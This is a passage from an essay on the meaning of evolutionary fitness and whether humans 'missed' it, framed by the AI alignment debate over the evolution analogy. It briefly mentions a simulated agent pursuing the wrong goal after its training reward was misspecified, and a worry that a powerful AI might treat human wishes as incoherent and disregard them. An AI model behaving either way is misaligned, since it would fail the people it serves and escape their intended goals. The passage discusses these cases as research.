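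The *expected* number of descendants after ten years is still higher for the risky type, at about 3,325. Most of that figure comes from rare cases with unusually many wet years. Ten wet years in a row would give the risky plant over a million descendants, but the chance of this is one in 1,024. The chance that the risky type is ahead is about 17% after ten years and less than one in a thousand after a hundred. So which type does better depends on whether the goal is to maximise expected descendants or the chance of having more descendants than rivals.

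This result depends on all the risky plants having the same weather. If each plant's luck were independent, about half of them would do well every year, and a large population of the risky type would grow by a factor close to 2.25 each year. The ordinary average would then be the right measure.

Smith and colleagues discuss a more realistic version, in which seeds can either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. In a constant environment, the best strategy is for every seed to germinate at once. But if drought kills all the seedlings in some years, a type whose seeds all germinate at once dies out in the first drought, so the best strategy is to keep some seeds dormant.

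The answer depends on the definition of fitness. A new mutation starts out in very few organisms, so it can easily disappear by chance. In 1927, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of surviving. With an advantage of 5%, about nine in ten of these mutations disappear. A rare type therefore benefits more from caution than its growth rate suggests. Smith and colleagues found that plants should hold back more seeds to maximise the chance that a new type takes over than to maximise its long-run growth.

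It also matters whether we measure growth per generation or per year. Suppose two families each double in size every generation, but one has its children at 20 and the other at 40. Their fitness per generation is equal, but after 120 years the first family has multiplied by 64 and the second by 8. In a population that only replaces itself, this difference disappears, because multiplying by one changes nothing, however often it is done. After a disaster that kills much of a population, selection can favour types that live and breed faster even if they leave no more offspring over a lifetime.

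### Alleles, organisms and groups

Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass on one of them, chosen at random, to each child. An allele then usually has only one way of spreading, which is to help its carrier or its carrier's relatives to reproduce. The exception is meiotic drive, in which an allele gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. (Meiosis is the cell division that produces them.)

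Suppose a driving allele gets into 90% of a male's sperm and reduces the number of his offspring by a fifth. A normal male has ten offspring, and each of his two alleles reaches five of them on average. A male with one copy of the driving allele has only eight offspring, but on average 7.2 of them carry it, so the allele leaves more copies than a normal one while lowering the male's reproductive success.

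Most of the male's other alleles lose as well, since each now reaches four offspring instead of five. An allele elsewhere in the genome that suppressed the drive could therefore spread. This makes it hard to speak of what is good for "the genes" of an organism, because they don't all gain from the same things. Okasha describes a real case in fruit flies, where a variant X chromosome disables all sperm carrying a Y, so affected males have no sons. If every X chromosome in a population were of this kind, the population would soon run out of males and die out.

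Cannell thought that selection between groups would limit such damage. A species consists of many local populations, and those in which a harmful allele has spread too far will shrink and gradually be replaced by others. TekhneMakre didn't deny this, but thought that the vast majority of selection takes place among alleles within a species. That is plausible, because individuals are born and die much more often than groups do. But where selection between groups matters, it can favour a different kind of organism, as the poultry breeders found when they bred from the best groups of hens instead of the best individual layers.

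### What Fisher's theorem does and doesn't establish

Even if we settle on one definition of fitness, selection may not maximise it. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, behavioural ecologists routinely assume that selection maximises fitness in some sense, but most population geneticists, who work on the mathematics of allele frequencies, doubt that anything could justify the assumption.

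R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, is the most famous result that seems to justify the idea that selection maximises one quantity. Fisher wrote that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average, and it can't be negative. So the theorem appears to imply that average fitness never falls.

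Its exact meaning is narrower. For separate generations, it comes to this:

change in average fitness from changes in allele frequency alone = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

"Additive" variance is the part we can predict by adding the average effects of each organism's alleles, ignoring the effects of particular combinations. "Alone" means we calculate the change as if those average effects had stayed the same.

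In a hypothetical population of asexual plants, half are low bushes, which leave 1.0 offspring each, and half have trunks and leave 1.2 because they get more light. The average is 1.1. Each type differs from it by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. In the next generation, the share of plants with trunks is 0.5 × 1.2/1.1, or about 54.5%. If each type still left as many offspring as before, the average would now be about 1.109. The increase is about 0.009, which is the variance divided by the original average (0.01 ÷ 1.1), as Fisher's theorem predicts.

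But trunks cast shade. Suppose that every plant loses 0.04 offspring for each ten-point rise in the percentage of plants with trunks. The rise of 4.5 points then reduces each plant's offspring by about 0.018, and the true average falls to 1.091. Fisher's theorem is correct about the gain of 0.009 but leaves out this larger loss.

Each plant left 1.2 offspring when all of them were bushes, but only 1.0 once all of them had trunks. Trunks spread anyway, because at every stage in between, a plant with a trunk left more offspring than a bush beside it. In the end every plant was putting energy into wood, and none had more light than its neighbours. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type depends on how common the types are. Birch summarises more than fifty years of research as showing that under frequency-dependent selection, average fitness doesn't reliably rise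 and is rarely at a maximum when evolution stops.

Fisher knew that average fitness could fall and gave an example in 1941. In 1972, George Price worked out that Fisher's theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness. Biologists still disagree about whether this part should be called "the change due to natural selection".

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that changes in the fitness of each type in the following year aren't part of selection, because selection works without foresight and these changes come after it has acted. Birch had already objected to this view in Grafen's earlier papers, on the grounds that selection often causes the later changes. For example, a wood may become shadier because selection has made plants with trunks more common. Describing what selection does "in a constant environment" means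 describing something that can't happen in such a wood, since selection changes the environment whenever it acts.

Grafen's reading seems natural for a single moment and Birch's for a longer history. Neither reading makes Fisher's theorem a proof that selection maximises average fitness. In his paper, Grafen sets maximisation aside and defends only the more modest idea that selection is an improving process.

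Average fitness can also fall when the fitness of each combination of genes stays fixed, as the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 with a two-gene model. Sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations, so parents can do well because of a combination that their children don't inherit.

### Organisms that act as if they were maximising

The forest of tall trees does show something that looks like maximisation. Each tree does best by being tall because its neighbours are tall. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. So perhaps selection maximises each organism's own fitness, given what the others are doing, rather than the population's average fitness.

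Grafen has spent many years trying to put this idea on a firm mathematical footing, in what he calls the Formal Darwinism project. As Birch explains, it connects two pieces of mathematics. One is a version of the Price equation, named after the same George Price:

change in the average of a heritable score = covariance of the score with fitness ÷ average fitness

The score might be the number of copies of an allele that an organism carries. Covariance is positive when organisms with high scores tend to have more offspring. The other piece, which comes from economics, is a list of the options open to an organism and a quantity, the maximand, by which to rank them.

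Grafen proved four links between the two:

1. If every organism already takes the best option, no heritable score can change through selection, and no other option on the list would spread if it appeared.
2. If all organisms do equally badly, nothing changes for the moment, but a better option would spread.
3. If some do better than others, the frequency of each allele changes according to its covariance with the maximand.
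4. If nothing can change and no option on the list would spread, every organism must be taking the best option.

In 2002 Grafen proved these links for organisms that don't affect one another, where the quantity maximised is the organism's own expected number of offspring relative to the average. In 2006 he extended the proofs to social behaviour, where that quantity had to be inclusive fitness. This is probably the closest anyone has come to proving that selection makes organisms act as if they wanted to maximise inclusive fitness. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, meiosis is fair, all organisms face the same options with the same results, and fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is.

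Birch accepts the proofs but denies they show that selection leads organisms to maximise anything. Grafen's links identify a special state in which every organism takes the best option, but they don't show that populations reach this state or stay in it.

The sickle-cell allele illustrates the problem. One copy protects people against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, so people with exactly one copy are fittest where malaria is common. In a population where everyone had one copy, no one would be fitter than anyone else and no available option would be better, so by Grafen's first link there would be nothing for selection to favour. But a quarter of the next generation would inherit two copies and another quarter would inherit none, so half would no longer have the best combination. In real populations, the allele's frequency settles at a stable point where many people have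 either two copies or none, although selection could still favour a better option if one appeared.

Other populations never settle into a stable mix of types. When three types each beat one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, each spreads in turn without making the organisms any better adapted overall. Grafen himself has pointed to cases like the sickle-cell allele, and conceded in 2014 that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

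A defender could answer that mutation will eventually remove such obstacles, for example by producing an allele that protects against malaria and is harmless in two copies. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar, which makes several temporary stops before it reaches the last one. Birch thinks this hope is reasonable if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genetics are flexible enough. But we can't establish mathematically whether either condition held for a particular trait, and the idea can't be used in Grafen's proofs, which assume that there is no mutation.

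Birch suggests working backwards from the traits that do come close to the best available design. If selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, those conditions probably held, at least roughly, while such a trait was evolving, and biologists can look for evidence that they did. On this view, biologists have to establish maximisation trait by trait and can't assume it of evolution in general.

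### When effects don't add up

Inclusive fitness has the further difficulty that it requires us to divide up offspring according to who caused them. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the whole theory in *Nature*. Their attack was especially divisive because Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters (Woodford, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, 2019). A reply with 137 signatories accused the three of "a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory" (quoted in Birch and Okasha, 2015).

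Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) continued this criticism in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, arguing that Hamilton's way of calculating a trait's success, as a sum of separate effects weighted by relatedness, works in only a small subset of cases.

We can't always say how many offspring each individual caused. Suppose two sisters can build a fish trap together but not alone, and the extra food lets them raise four more children between them. The trap needed both sisters, so each seems to have caused all four children, which makes eight. We could credit each sister with two, but nothing in the facts requires that split.

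Allen and colleagues concluded that evolution does not in general maximise inclusive fitness "or any other quantity". A hostile blog post, *Nowak and Wilson are at it again!* (2013), called this nonsense because optimisation models can represent any system that changes over time. Even if they can, that doesn't tell us what evolution maximises, since every process maximises something if we can choose the quantity after seeing the result. TekhneMakre objected to Cannell on much the same grounds, arguing that misalignment becomes impossible by definition if you pick out an extreme result of a search and then say the search was for that result all along.

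In one of the better replies, *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch (2017) concedes that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are unlikely to be exactly true in any real population. He argues that they are approximately true when selection is weak, which here means that alleles make only small differences. Hamilton had separate reasons for thinking that complex adaptations build up through such small differences.

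The fish trap shows why weak selection helps. Suppose the sisters already work on traps for an hour a day, and an allele makes its carriers work one minute more. An extra minute from either sister has a definite value, given how much both already work, and if both add a minute, the gain is almost exactly twice as large. The effects of small changes add up even where the effects of large ones don't, so we can again say how much of the gain each sister caused.

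Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, call it "uncontested" that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, accurately predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models than inclusive fitness does. They still defend inclusive fitness because biologists need some account of what an organism appears designed to do, and counting offspring doesn't provide one for social behaviour. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, re-examine models where other theorists had looked for inclusive fitness maximisation and not found it. They argue that those theorists hadn't used Hamilton's definition. When they use it, and let organisms choose between behaviours at random with certain probabilities, they find that selection does maximise inclusive fitness in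 those models.

### The search for an organism's goal

In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) combined biology and game theory to address this question. They supposed that evolution has arrived at a strategy that no mutant can displace, and asked whether there is something that each organism following it appears to be trying to maximise.

The model contains an unlimited number of patches, each with the same fixed number of adults. The adults interact with their neighbours, possibly over many moves, and reproduce asexually. Some of the young migrate to other patches, and all the young compete to replace adults that have died. When migration is rare, neighbours tend to be close relatives. With two adults to a patch and one death at a time, relatedness between neighbours is about 0.82 if one in ten of the young migrates, and 0.33 if half of them do.

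A strategy is uninvadable if every mutant strategy that appears among organisms following it is certain to die out. Lehmann and colleagues proved that a strategy is uninvadable when no mutant has a higher "lineage fitness" than the residents. Lineage fitness is the average fitness of all members of a mutant's local family line for as long as the line survives in its patch. Lineage fitness is therefore at a maximum, but it belongs to a gene's lineage over many generations and not to an organism. An individual can't pursue it through its own choices as it might pursue food.

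They then tested two goals an individual could have. The first was its own fitness plus its neighbours' fitness multiplied by relatedness. Textbooks often present inclusive fitness this way, although Hamilton defined it differently. The second was the fitness the individual would have if some of its neighbours copied its behaviour, weighted by the chance that they belong to its family line. In general, neither goal leads to exactly the uninvadable strategies.

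For the first goal, they gave a counterexample with two adults to a patch, where the number of young that an adult produces is proportional to

1 + αx − βxy − γx²

Here x is the adult's own level of some activity and y is its neighbour's. α sets the benefit of the activity, γ sets its cost, and β sets how much the neighbour's activity reduces the benefit. When all three are 1, the best strategy for an organism with the first goal is also uninvadable. When β is 2, γ is 0.01 and few of the young migrate, organisms with that goal would not settle on the uninvadable strategy. When β is −1, so that neighbours' activities reinforce each other, and γ is 0.5, these organisms would settle on a strategy that mutants can invade. The mismatches occur when migration is low, which is when relatives interact most and inclusive fitness should matter most.

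When selection is weak, organisms do behave as if each were maximising a particular quantity, under almost any rules for their interactions. This quantity is a weighted sum of three terms based on material payoffs, meaning the resources that affect survival and reproduction. The terms are the individual's own payoff, the payoff everyone in the group would get if they all behaved as the individual does, and the difference between the individual's payoff and its neighbours' payoffs. The difference matters because neighbours compete for the same places. So even in this favourable case, the apparent goal is a mixture of self-interest, group interest and local rivalry, and an organism could pursue it without any idea of fitness.

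### A dispute about Hamilton's definition

Biologists also disagree about how to define inclusive fitness. In 2019 Fromhage and Jennions proposed replacing Hamilton's measure with "folk inclusive fitness", which doesn't subtract the offspring an organism owes to others' help. It counts all of the organism's own offspring, plus the extra offspring it causes its relatives to have, weighted by relatedness. The woman in the earlier example, who raised four children (one of them thanks to her sister) and helped her brother raise two more, has an inclusive fitness of 4 by Hamilton's measure and a folk inclusive fitness of 5.

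Fromhage and colleagues argued that the subtraction leads to absurd results. Suppose a father can save only one of his two drowning children, and he raised the first without help and the second with it. If the second doesn't count towards his inclusive fitness, he should save the first, but the children's history makes no difference to how many copies of his alleles survive. Similarly, a termite queen can't reproduce without her workers, so all her offspring would count towards the workers' inclusive fitness and none towards hers.

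Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that this misreads Hamilton. They say we should subtract only the effects of help that differs from what is normal in the population, and keep the effects of help that everyone receives. On this reading, the woman loses credit for her fourth child only if her sister helped more than sisters in that population usually do. The father has no reason to prefer either child, and a queen does far better than any of her workers.

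They also set two conditions for anything that selection could make organisms maximise. The organism must be able to control it, and selection must favour genes that increase it. Folk inclusive fitness fails the first condition because it includes the results of other organisms' behaviour. It fails the second because it counts some offspring twice. An allele that makes full siblings help each other spreads only if the benefit is more than twice the cost, as Hamilton's rule requires, but the folk measure implies that it spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

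Fromhage and Jennions were aware of the double counting and proposed a correction, which is to compare an organism's total with what it would have been if that organism alone had behaved differently. Wild and West show that in their examples the corrected measure gives the same predictions as inclusive fitness, and they see this as a reason not to bother with it. But this result also makes the dispute less serious for anyone who wants to know which acts selection favours. The two measures give different totals for the same woman, but the same value for the difference it makes if she helps her brother.

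### Where the definitions agree

Several of these biologists would now accept a similar compromise. Smith and colleagues explicitly don't claim that evolution maximises fitness under any of the definitions they review, and they propose another definition for cases in which selection keeps two types in a population indefinitely. Wild and West, who strongly defend inclusive fitness, call its maximisation a useful approximation and rely on weak selection.

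The approximation is good when an allele makes a small difference to its carriers, has a fair chance of reaching each child, and has little effect on the size of the population. It also helps if the population is fairly steady and if bad luck affects individuals separately instead of all at once. For example, if an allele helps children survive a common fever, its carriers leave more surviving offspring, it makes up a growing share of the population, its lineage grows faster, and its carriers have higher inclusive fitness, so we don't need to specify which of these we mean by "fitter".

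Many of the examples in the alignment debate also don't depend on which definition of fitness is used. A healthy adult who could easily raise children but has none, and does nothing for the children of relatives, has low fitness by every measure that applies to a whole organism. A taste for sugar that leads to early illness usually lowers fitness by all of these measures too.

The choice of definition matters much more when the instruction is to *maximise* fitness. Someone following it would have to decide whether to have children early or late, and whether to risk everything on one very large family or spread the risk. The definition also matters when the question is about a whole species. Cannell argues that humans have succeeded by counting gene copies, and TekhneMakre rejected this argument because people plainly don't do what they can to increase the share of their own alleles.

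## Does fitness count DNA, traits or descendants?

All the measures of fitness discussed so far count offspring or copies of alleles, so they assume we can recognise an offspring or a copy when we see one. For our ancestors this was never difficult. A child carried DNA from both parents, took after them in some ways and was their descendant, and nobody could have one of these without the other two. Whatever led people to pass on more DNA also led them to pass on more of their traits and to have more descendants, so selection couldn't favour one of the three over the others. (Nieces and nephews aren't descendants, but they too come with family DNA and family traits together, and Hamilton's measure allows for them.)

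A future technology might separate the three. One argument that people don't care about fitness relies on imagining that it has.

### Children without DNA

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and adds years of healthy life, without changing their personality or causing other harm. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it. Some families might refuse at first, but if the treatment proved cheap and reliable, it would eventually be everywhere. They use this to argue that hardly anyone cares about the genes themselves.

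They accept that a few people may truly care about their genes. But they suspect that some people who try to spread their genes as widely as possible mostly enjoy beating the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children instead if such children became common.

Nobody can test the prediction yet, but it is believable, since few parents would choose illness for a child to preserve DNA. Its relevance to fitness depends on whether selection favoured DNA as such. Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence from sperm and egg banks doesn't depend on this. Donating gives a person more descendants and passes on more of their DNA and traits, so people who show no interest in donating are passing up all three.

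### Two meanings of "gene"

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse two meanings of "gene". A Mendelian gene is a basic unit of heredity, whatever it consists of. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a functional RNA. The two normally coincide in animals, but the post argues that selection works on Mendelian genes.

Organisms don't carry spare genomes in their cells, which is evidence that fitness doesn't count DNA molecules. DNA takes up a very small share of many animals' resources, so a few extra copies per cell would use almost no more. If selection favoured DNA molecules themselves, those copies should have raised fitness enormously. Instead, some cells get rid of their only genome. Human red blood cells lose their nuclei, and so do neurons in one species of tiny wasp.

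Biologists also worked out much of the mathematics of selection before they knew what genes were made of. Haldane and Fisher published their results in 1927 and 1930, but the first strong evidence that genes consist of DNA came in 1944. Haldane's and Fisher's equations apply just as well to influenza viruses, whose genes are RNA. Many biologists think that the earliest life also had RNA genes. If so, our distant ancestors switched from RNA to DNA, and biologists don't regard this as a failure to achieve fitness.

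On this view, passing on one's traits is the same as propagating one's genes, so Yudkowsky and Soares concede the main point when they grant that people may care about traits. The blogger also claims that most people are somewhat "aligned" with propagating their genes, because they want there to be many future people who resemble them in body and behaviour.

The objection to counting molecules wherever they happen to be is a good one, but it doesn't rule out counting only the DNA that reaches later generations. A spare genome in a liver cell dies with the liver, so someone who counted only inherited DNA would also expect no padding there. The blogger mentions in a footnote that transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places in the genome, are a complication. When they copy themselves in cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, children can inherit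 the extra copies. Nearly half of the human genome consists of such elements or their remains, so padding does build up where offspring inherit it.

The claim about resemblance is weaker. Selection works on differences, but most of the ways future people will resemble us, such as having two eyes and being able to talk, are common to everyone. Someone who wanted the future to contain many humans would be satisfied even if they all descended from strangers, though the alleles that set that person apart might then have disappeared. A wish for grandchildren with the family's talent for music is closer to what selection favours.

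Even people with this kind of wish tend to be selective about which traits it covers. Shoshannah Tekofsky, commenting on Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), considers herself fairly close to someone who optimises for inclusive genetic fitness. She identifies with a "bloodline", but doesn't count her mediocre eyesight as part of it. Under selection, though, an allele for poor eyesight spreads or disappears by the same rule as any other. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects more generally that people don't value duplicating their traits as an end in itself, and care about many other things instead.

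### Vats, cell lines and clones

We can compare the ways of counting by applying them to unusual cases. "Heritable variants" here means the versions of genes that distinguish one person from others, whatever molecule carries them.

| Case | More copies of one's DNA? | Heritable variants passed on? | More descendants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vat of one's DNA | Yes | No | No |
| A cell line that outlives its donor | Yes | Only from cell to cell | Cells, but no people |
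| A clone | Yes | Yes, all of them | Yes |
| A child whose new machinery copies the old alleles | No | Yes | Yes |
| A child with standard machinery | No | No | Yes |

Laboratories can turn one copy of a piece of DNA into more than a billion by doubling it thirty times. A vat of such copies is the easiest case to rule out, because they don't do anything that leads to further copies. If fitness counted molecules, an afternoon of this copying would add more to it than any family could. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby describes the missing steps in *On the False Allure of Group Selection* (2023). A set of genes must have recurrent effects on organisms, those effects must interact with the world, and the net result must be more replicas of the genes in later generations. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* likewise says that selection doesn't favour organisms that spray their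 DNA everywhere, except in special cases where the surroundings help the DNA to produce more of the organism.

Counting information instead of molecules has the same problem as the vat. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell calls the units of replication "ultimately just bit sequences". At two bits per letter, the human genome's roughly three billion letters take up about 750 megabytes, so anyone with a large disk could store thousands of copies.

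The cell line is a harder case. Doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without her knowledge shortly before she died in 1951, and descendants of those cells still grow in laboratories around the world. The cells vary, and faster-dividing ones can crowd out the others, so selection acts on them, but it favours traits of cells. Any alleles that affected Lacks's height or voice are copied too, but not because of those effects. If fitness counted copies of her alleles, the cells would make Lacks very successful, but a biologist measuring her reproductive success would count her children and leave out the cells.

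A clone is worth two ordinary children if we count copies of alleles but only one if we count descendants, because a given allele is certain to be in a clone but has a one-half chance of reaching an ordinary child. The same difference also arises among animals that reproduce both with and without sex, such as aphids. An allele that made a female clone herself, without reducing the number of her offspring, would reach all of them instead of half. Other things being equal, it would spread, although she had no more descendants than before. So where evolution has separated the two measures, counting alleles gives the better prediction.

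Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify what treated children would pass on to their own children, so the child without DNA could be either of two cases. In the first, the new machinery contains a working counterpart of every allele, and each parent passes on one of each pair at random. Hamilton's rule and the moth arithmetic would then apply exactly as before. The family would have lost only the DNA molecule, so if parents accepted this treatment, we would learn only that they didn't care about that molecule.

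Now suppose that every treated child received the same standard machinery. The children would keep their own faces and personalities, but they wouldn't pass on the family's variants. If parents accepted this too, it would be much better evidence that they don't care about their genes in either sense of the word, so this is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares need. Parents might well accept it, since having a child who never gets cancer seems much more important than having grandchildren who inherit the family's looks.

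### Fodor's polar bears

If the new machinery copies every allele, parents who choose it have complete success by one measure and none by another. One might then ask whether selection had been favouring success by the first measure or the second. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, to whom Sober was replying in 2008, argued that we can't use the theory of natural selection to answer such questions.

Fodor presented the argument to a general audience in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007). Polar bears are white, and in the Arctic anything white matches its surroundings. Did selection favour the bears for being white or for matching their surroundings? If a breeder had produced them, we could ask which property the breeder wanted. But selection has no mind, and the bears it acted on all had both properties or neither.

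Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out its main steps:

1. If there was selection for one trait and not for another that always accompanied it, then certain "what if" statements must be true. For example, the first trait would have spread even if the two had been separate.
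2. Such statements can be true only if selection is an agent with a mind, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on too many circumstances.
5. So there was no selection for one trait and not the other.

Sober accepts steps 1 and 3. He objects to step 4 on the grounds that the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on many things, including the masses of the sun, the moon and the stars, and there is still a law of gravity. Biology has some general results of the kind Fodor says are missing. For example, Fisher's model of sex ratios implies that in certain populations a surplus of males leads to selection for producing daughters.

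Sober's more basic reply, which he had illustrated with the toy, is that "selection for" describes a cause. Animals with hearts outlived animals without them because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. In principle we could check this by muffling the noise in some animals and stopping the pumping in others. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. The causal relations that such experiments test would exist even if there were no minds to design the experiments.

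Fodor had already answered replies like this in the London Review of Books, which published several rounds of letters about the essay. The philosopher Simon Blackburn had argued that the bears must have benefited from camouflage, not from whiteness itself, since mountain hares and ptarmigan change colour with the seasons and being white only helps when it matches the background. Fodor replied that he wasn't asking how we could find out which trait had helped. He said that hares played no part in the selection of the bears' colour, and that selection can't run experiments. In his words, "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." In a later letter he agreed that the two hypotheses differ over what would have happened in an orange landscape, but insisted that we can't tell from the theory of selection which is right.

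Sober's argument is stronger where one property has the useful effect and the other is a by-product. The noise of a heart didn't help animals survive, even if every heart that pumped also made noise. But DNA does affect survival. The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in another of the letters, described how the bears probably became white. A change in DNA altered some proteins, which made the fur paler, which made the bears harder for their prey to see, which let them catch more food and leave more cubs. Coyne and Kitcher thought nobody had to decide which of these steps there was selection "for". Every step contributed to the bears' success, whereas being born on a Thursday would not have, even if all the successful bears had been born on that day.

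So looking for causes rules out by-products but keeps every step in the causal chain. The philosopher Tim Lewens made a similar point about the bears. If we dyed them green and they did worse, that would be evidence of selection both for being white and for matching their surroundings, because they matched by being white. *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection*, a blog reply, compares the puzzle to knowing your father but not knowing that he is the masked man. The difficulty comes from the wording, because both descriptions refer to the same person.

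Biologists explaining why bears are white can leave open whether fitness counts DNA, traits or descendants, because the answer makes no difference in the evolutionary history they are describing. It matters in the DNA thought experiment, which removes one link and keeps the later ones.

Blackburn's point about hares suggests choosing the description that covers more cases. Camouflage helps animals of many colours, so it seems a better description of what mattered than whiteness. Heredity also works in influenza viruses, which have no DNA, so perhaps "whatever carries heredity" is a better description than "DNA". This preference is reasonable, but it is hard to know how far to broaden the description, because children also inherit languages, religions and trades. One commenter on Soares's post argued that any definition of human fitness that leaves out culture is meaningless. By that standard,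 adopting an unrelated child who takes up the parents' language and beliefs would add to their fitness, though it adds nothing by Hamilton's measure.

### What the past leaves open

Causal history settles some of the hard cases. A vat of DNA doesn't count, because it never helped anyone's alleles spread, and the aphids are a reason to count a clone as more than an ordinary child. But causal history doesn't settle whether to count a cell line, or a child whose new machinery copies the old alleles, because the record of past selection fits a "genomes only" criterion no better than one that includes other patterns carrying the same information. The commenter TurnTrout made this point in reply to Soares.

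Selection wouldn't stop if people replaced their DNA with other machinery that passed on traits faithfully. In their last letter to the London Review of Books, Coyne, Kitcher and three co-signatories say that selection requires variation in a trait, an effect of that variation on reproduction, and some means of inheritance. People with the new machinery would meet all three conditions, and some of their variants would spread at the expense of others. But to say whether the parents had kept their fitness or lost it all, we would also need to know whether a new unit counts as a copy of an old allele. We could adopt either convention, and we would have no reason, based on the past, to call the other a mistake.

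The simulated mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese plainly failed by the researchers' rule, which rewarded reaching the cheese and still applied after they moved the cheese. Nobody wrote down a corresponding rule for fitness in advance, so we have none to consult about whether DNA-free children count.

Soares accepts much of this. He calls it nonsense to ask whether evolution "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genome. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a powerful AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too incoherent to have a clear meaning in new situations, and it might not care about them anyway. That may be a good reason to worry about AI, but this argument no longer uses humans as an example of creatures that missed a definite target. If nothing settles whether a DNA-free child counts toward fitness, it is unclear whether parents who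 choose the treatment have missed the target.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* contains a broader version of this objection. Selection fitted our ancestors to the environments they lived in, just as breeding fitted dogs to the environments people made for them. So, on this view, it is a mistake to fault humans for not wanting to maximise fitness in full generality. But a new environment doesn't always make the target unclear. A drug that sterilised a whole family would be as foreign to our ancestors as DNA replacement, and it would leave the family with less inherited DNA, fewer of its variants in the next generation and fewer descendants. Contraception is a milder case. When a couple use it to have one child instead of four, and don't make up the difference by helping relatives, all three counts are lower.

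## Could ancestral humans have wanted inclusive fitness?

Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964, so no ancestral human could have wanted it under that description. They could perhaps have wanted it under a simpler one, just as people wanted water long before anyone knew it was H₂O. But some evolutionary psychologists have argued that no creature could rely on such a goal to guide its behavior, whatever concepts it had. Our ancestors could easily have understood a simple substitute, the number of their grandchildren, but they don't seem to have pursued that single-mindedly either.

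### The missing concept

The concept of inclusive fitness depends on several discoveries. Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, and Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity in the 1860s. Relatedness is also a difficult idea. As Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, chimpanzees share about 95% of our genes, so relatedness can't mean overall genetic similarity. Someone who valued overall similarity would have almost no reason to prefer a sister to a stranger.

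People could have held a rough version of the goal without any of this. In the Book of Genesis, God promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars, which is meant as a great blessing. People in the ancestral environment presumably knew who their children, siblings and cousins were. One of them could have thought, "I want as many descendants as possible, and my brother's children count too, though less than mine." This goal leaves out Hamilton's exact weights and his subtraction, but it would usually favour the same choices.

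However, wanting fitness isn't enough to get it. Yudkowsky notes that biologists have only recently begun to understand the full range of what causes reproductive success, including the exchange of favours and costly signals. Without this knowledge, he writes, an agent that set out to maximise inclusive fitness "would fall flat on its face". For example, an ancestor might have stopped mourning the dead because mourning produces no children, and then lost the trust of everyone who noticed.

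Yudkowsky still thinks that a creature born with both the goal and the necessary knowledge is possible in principle. He speculates that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might produce one. So in his view, humans lack the goal because of how evolution builds brains.

### The case against a general fitness-seeker

Around 1990, several evolutionary psychologists made a stronger claim in reply to researchers such as Robin Dunbar, who had suggested that the variety of animal societies comes from applying a single rule, something like "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, answered that a mind with such a rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction is "win". The instruction correctly describes success but doesn't help the program choose a move.

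Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe an act's fitness consequences at the time of acting, as Tooby and Cosmides (1990) say in *The Past Explains the Present*. A mind therefore has to rely on cues that correlated with fitness in the past, such as sweetness or the sight of a healthy mate.

Suppose, for illustration, that sharing meat with neighbours raises a person's expected number of surviving grandchildren by 1%, from 4 to 4.04, while luck typically moves the number up or down by about 3. We would have to compare some 45,000 people who shared with 45,000 who didn't to distinguish the effect from chance. No individual could learn this from experience. But an allele that gave its carriers a 1% advantage could spread from 1% to 99% of a large population in about 920 generations, because selection in effect averages over all those lives. People can then inherit a liking for sharing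 without knowing that it leads to more surviving grandchildren.

Cues also stop working when circumstances change. In the ancestral environment, children who grew up together were usually siblings or other close relatives, and people seem to have evolved a mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone they lived with closely in early childhood. Unrelated children on Israeli kibbutzim grew up together in small groups and showed little sexual interest in each other as adults, so the cue that used to prevent incest ruled out suitable partners.

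Tooby and Cosmides generalise from this case. A mechanism that maximised fitness in every possible environment couldn't rely on any cue, because every cue means the opposite in some environment. Without cues, it would have no information and would decide at random. They conclude that the idea of an all-purpose fitness maximiser is incoherent.

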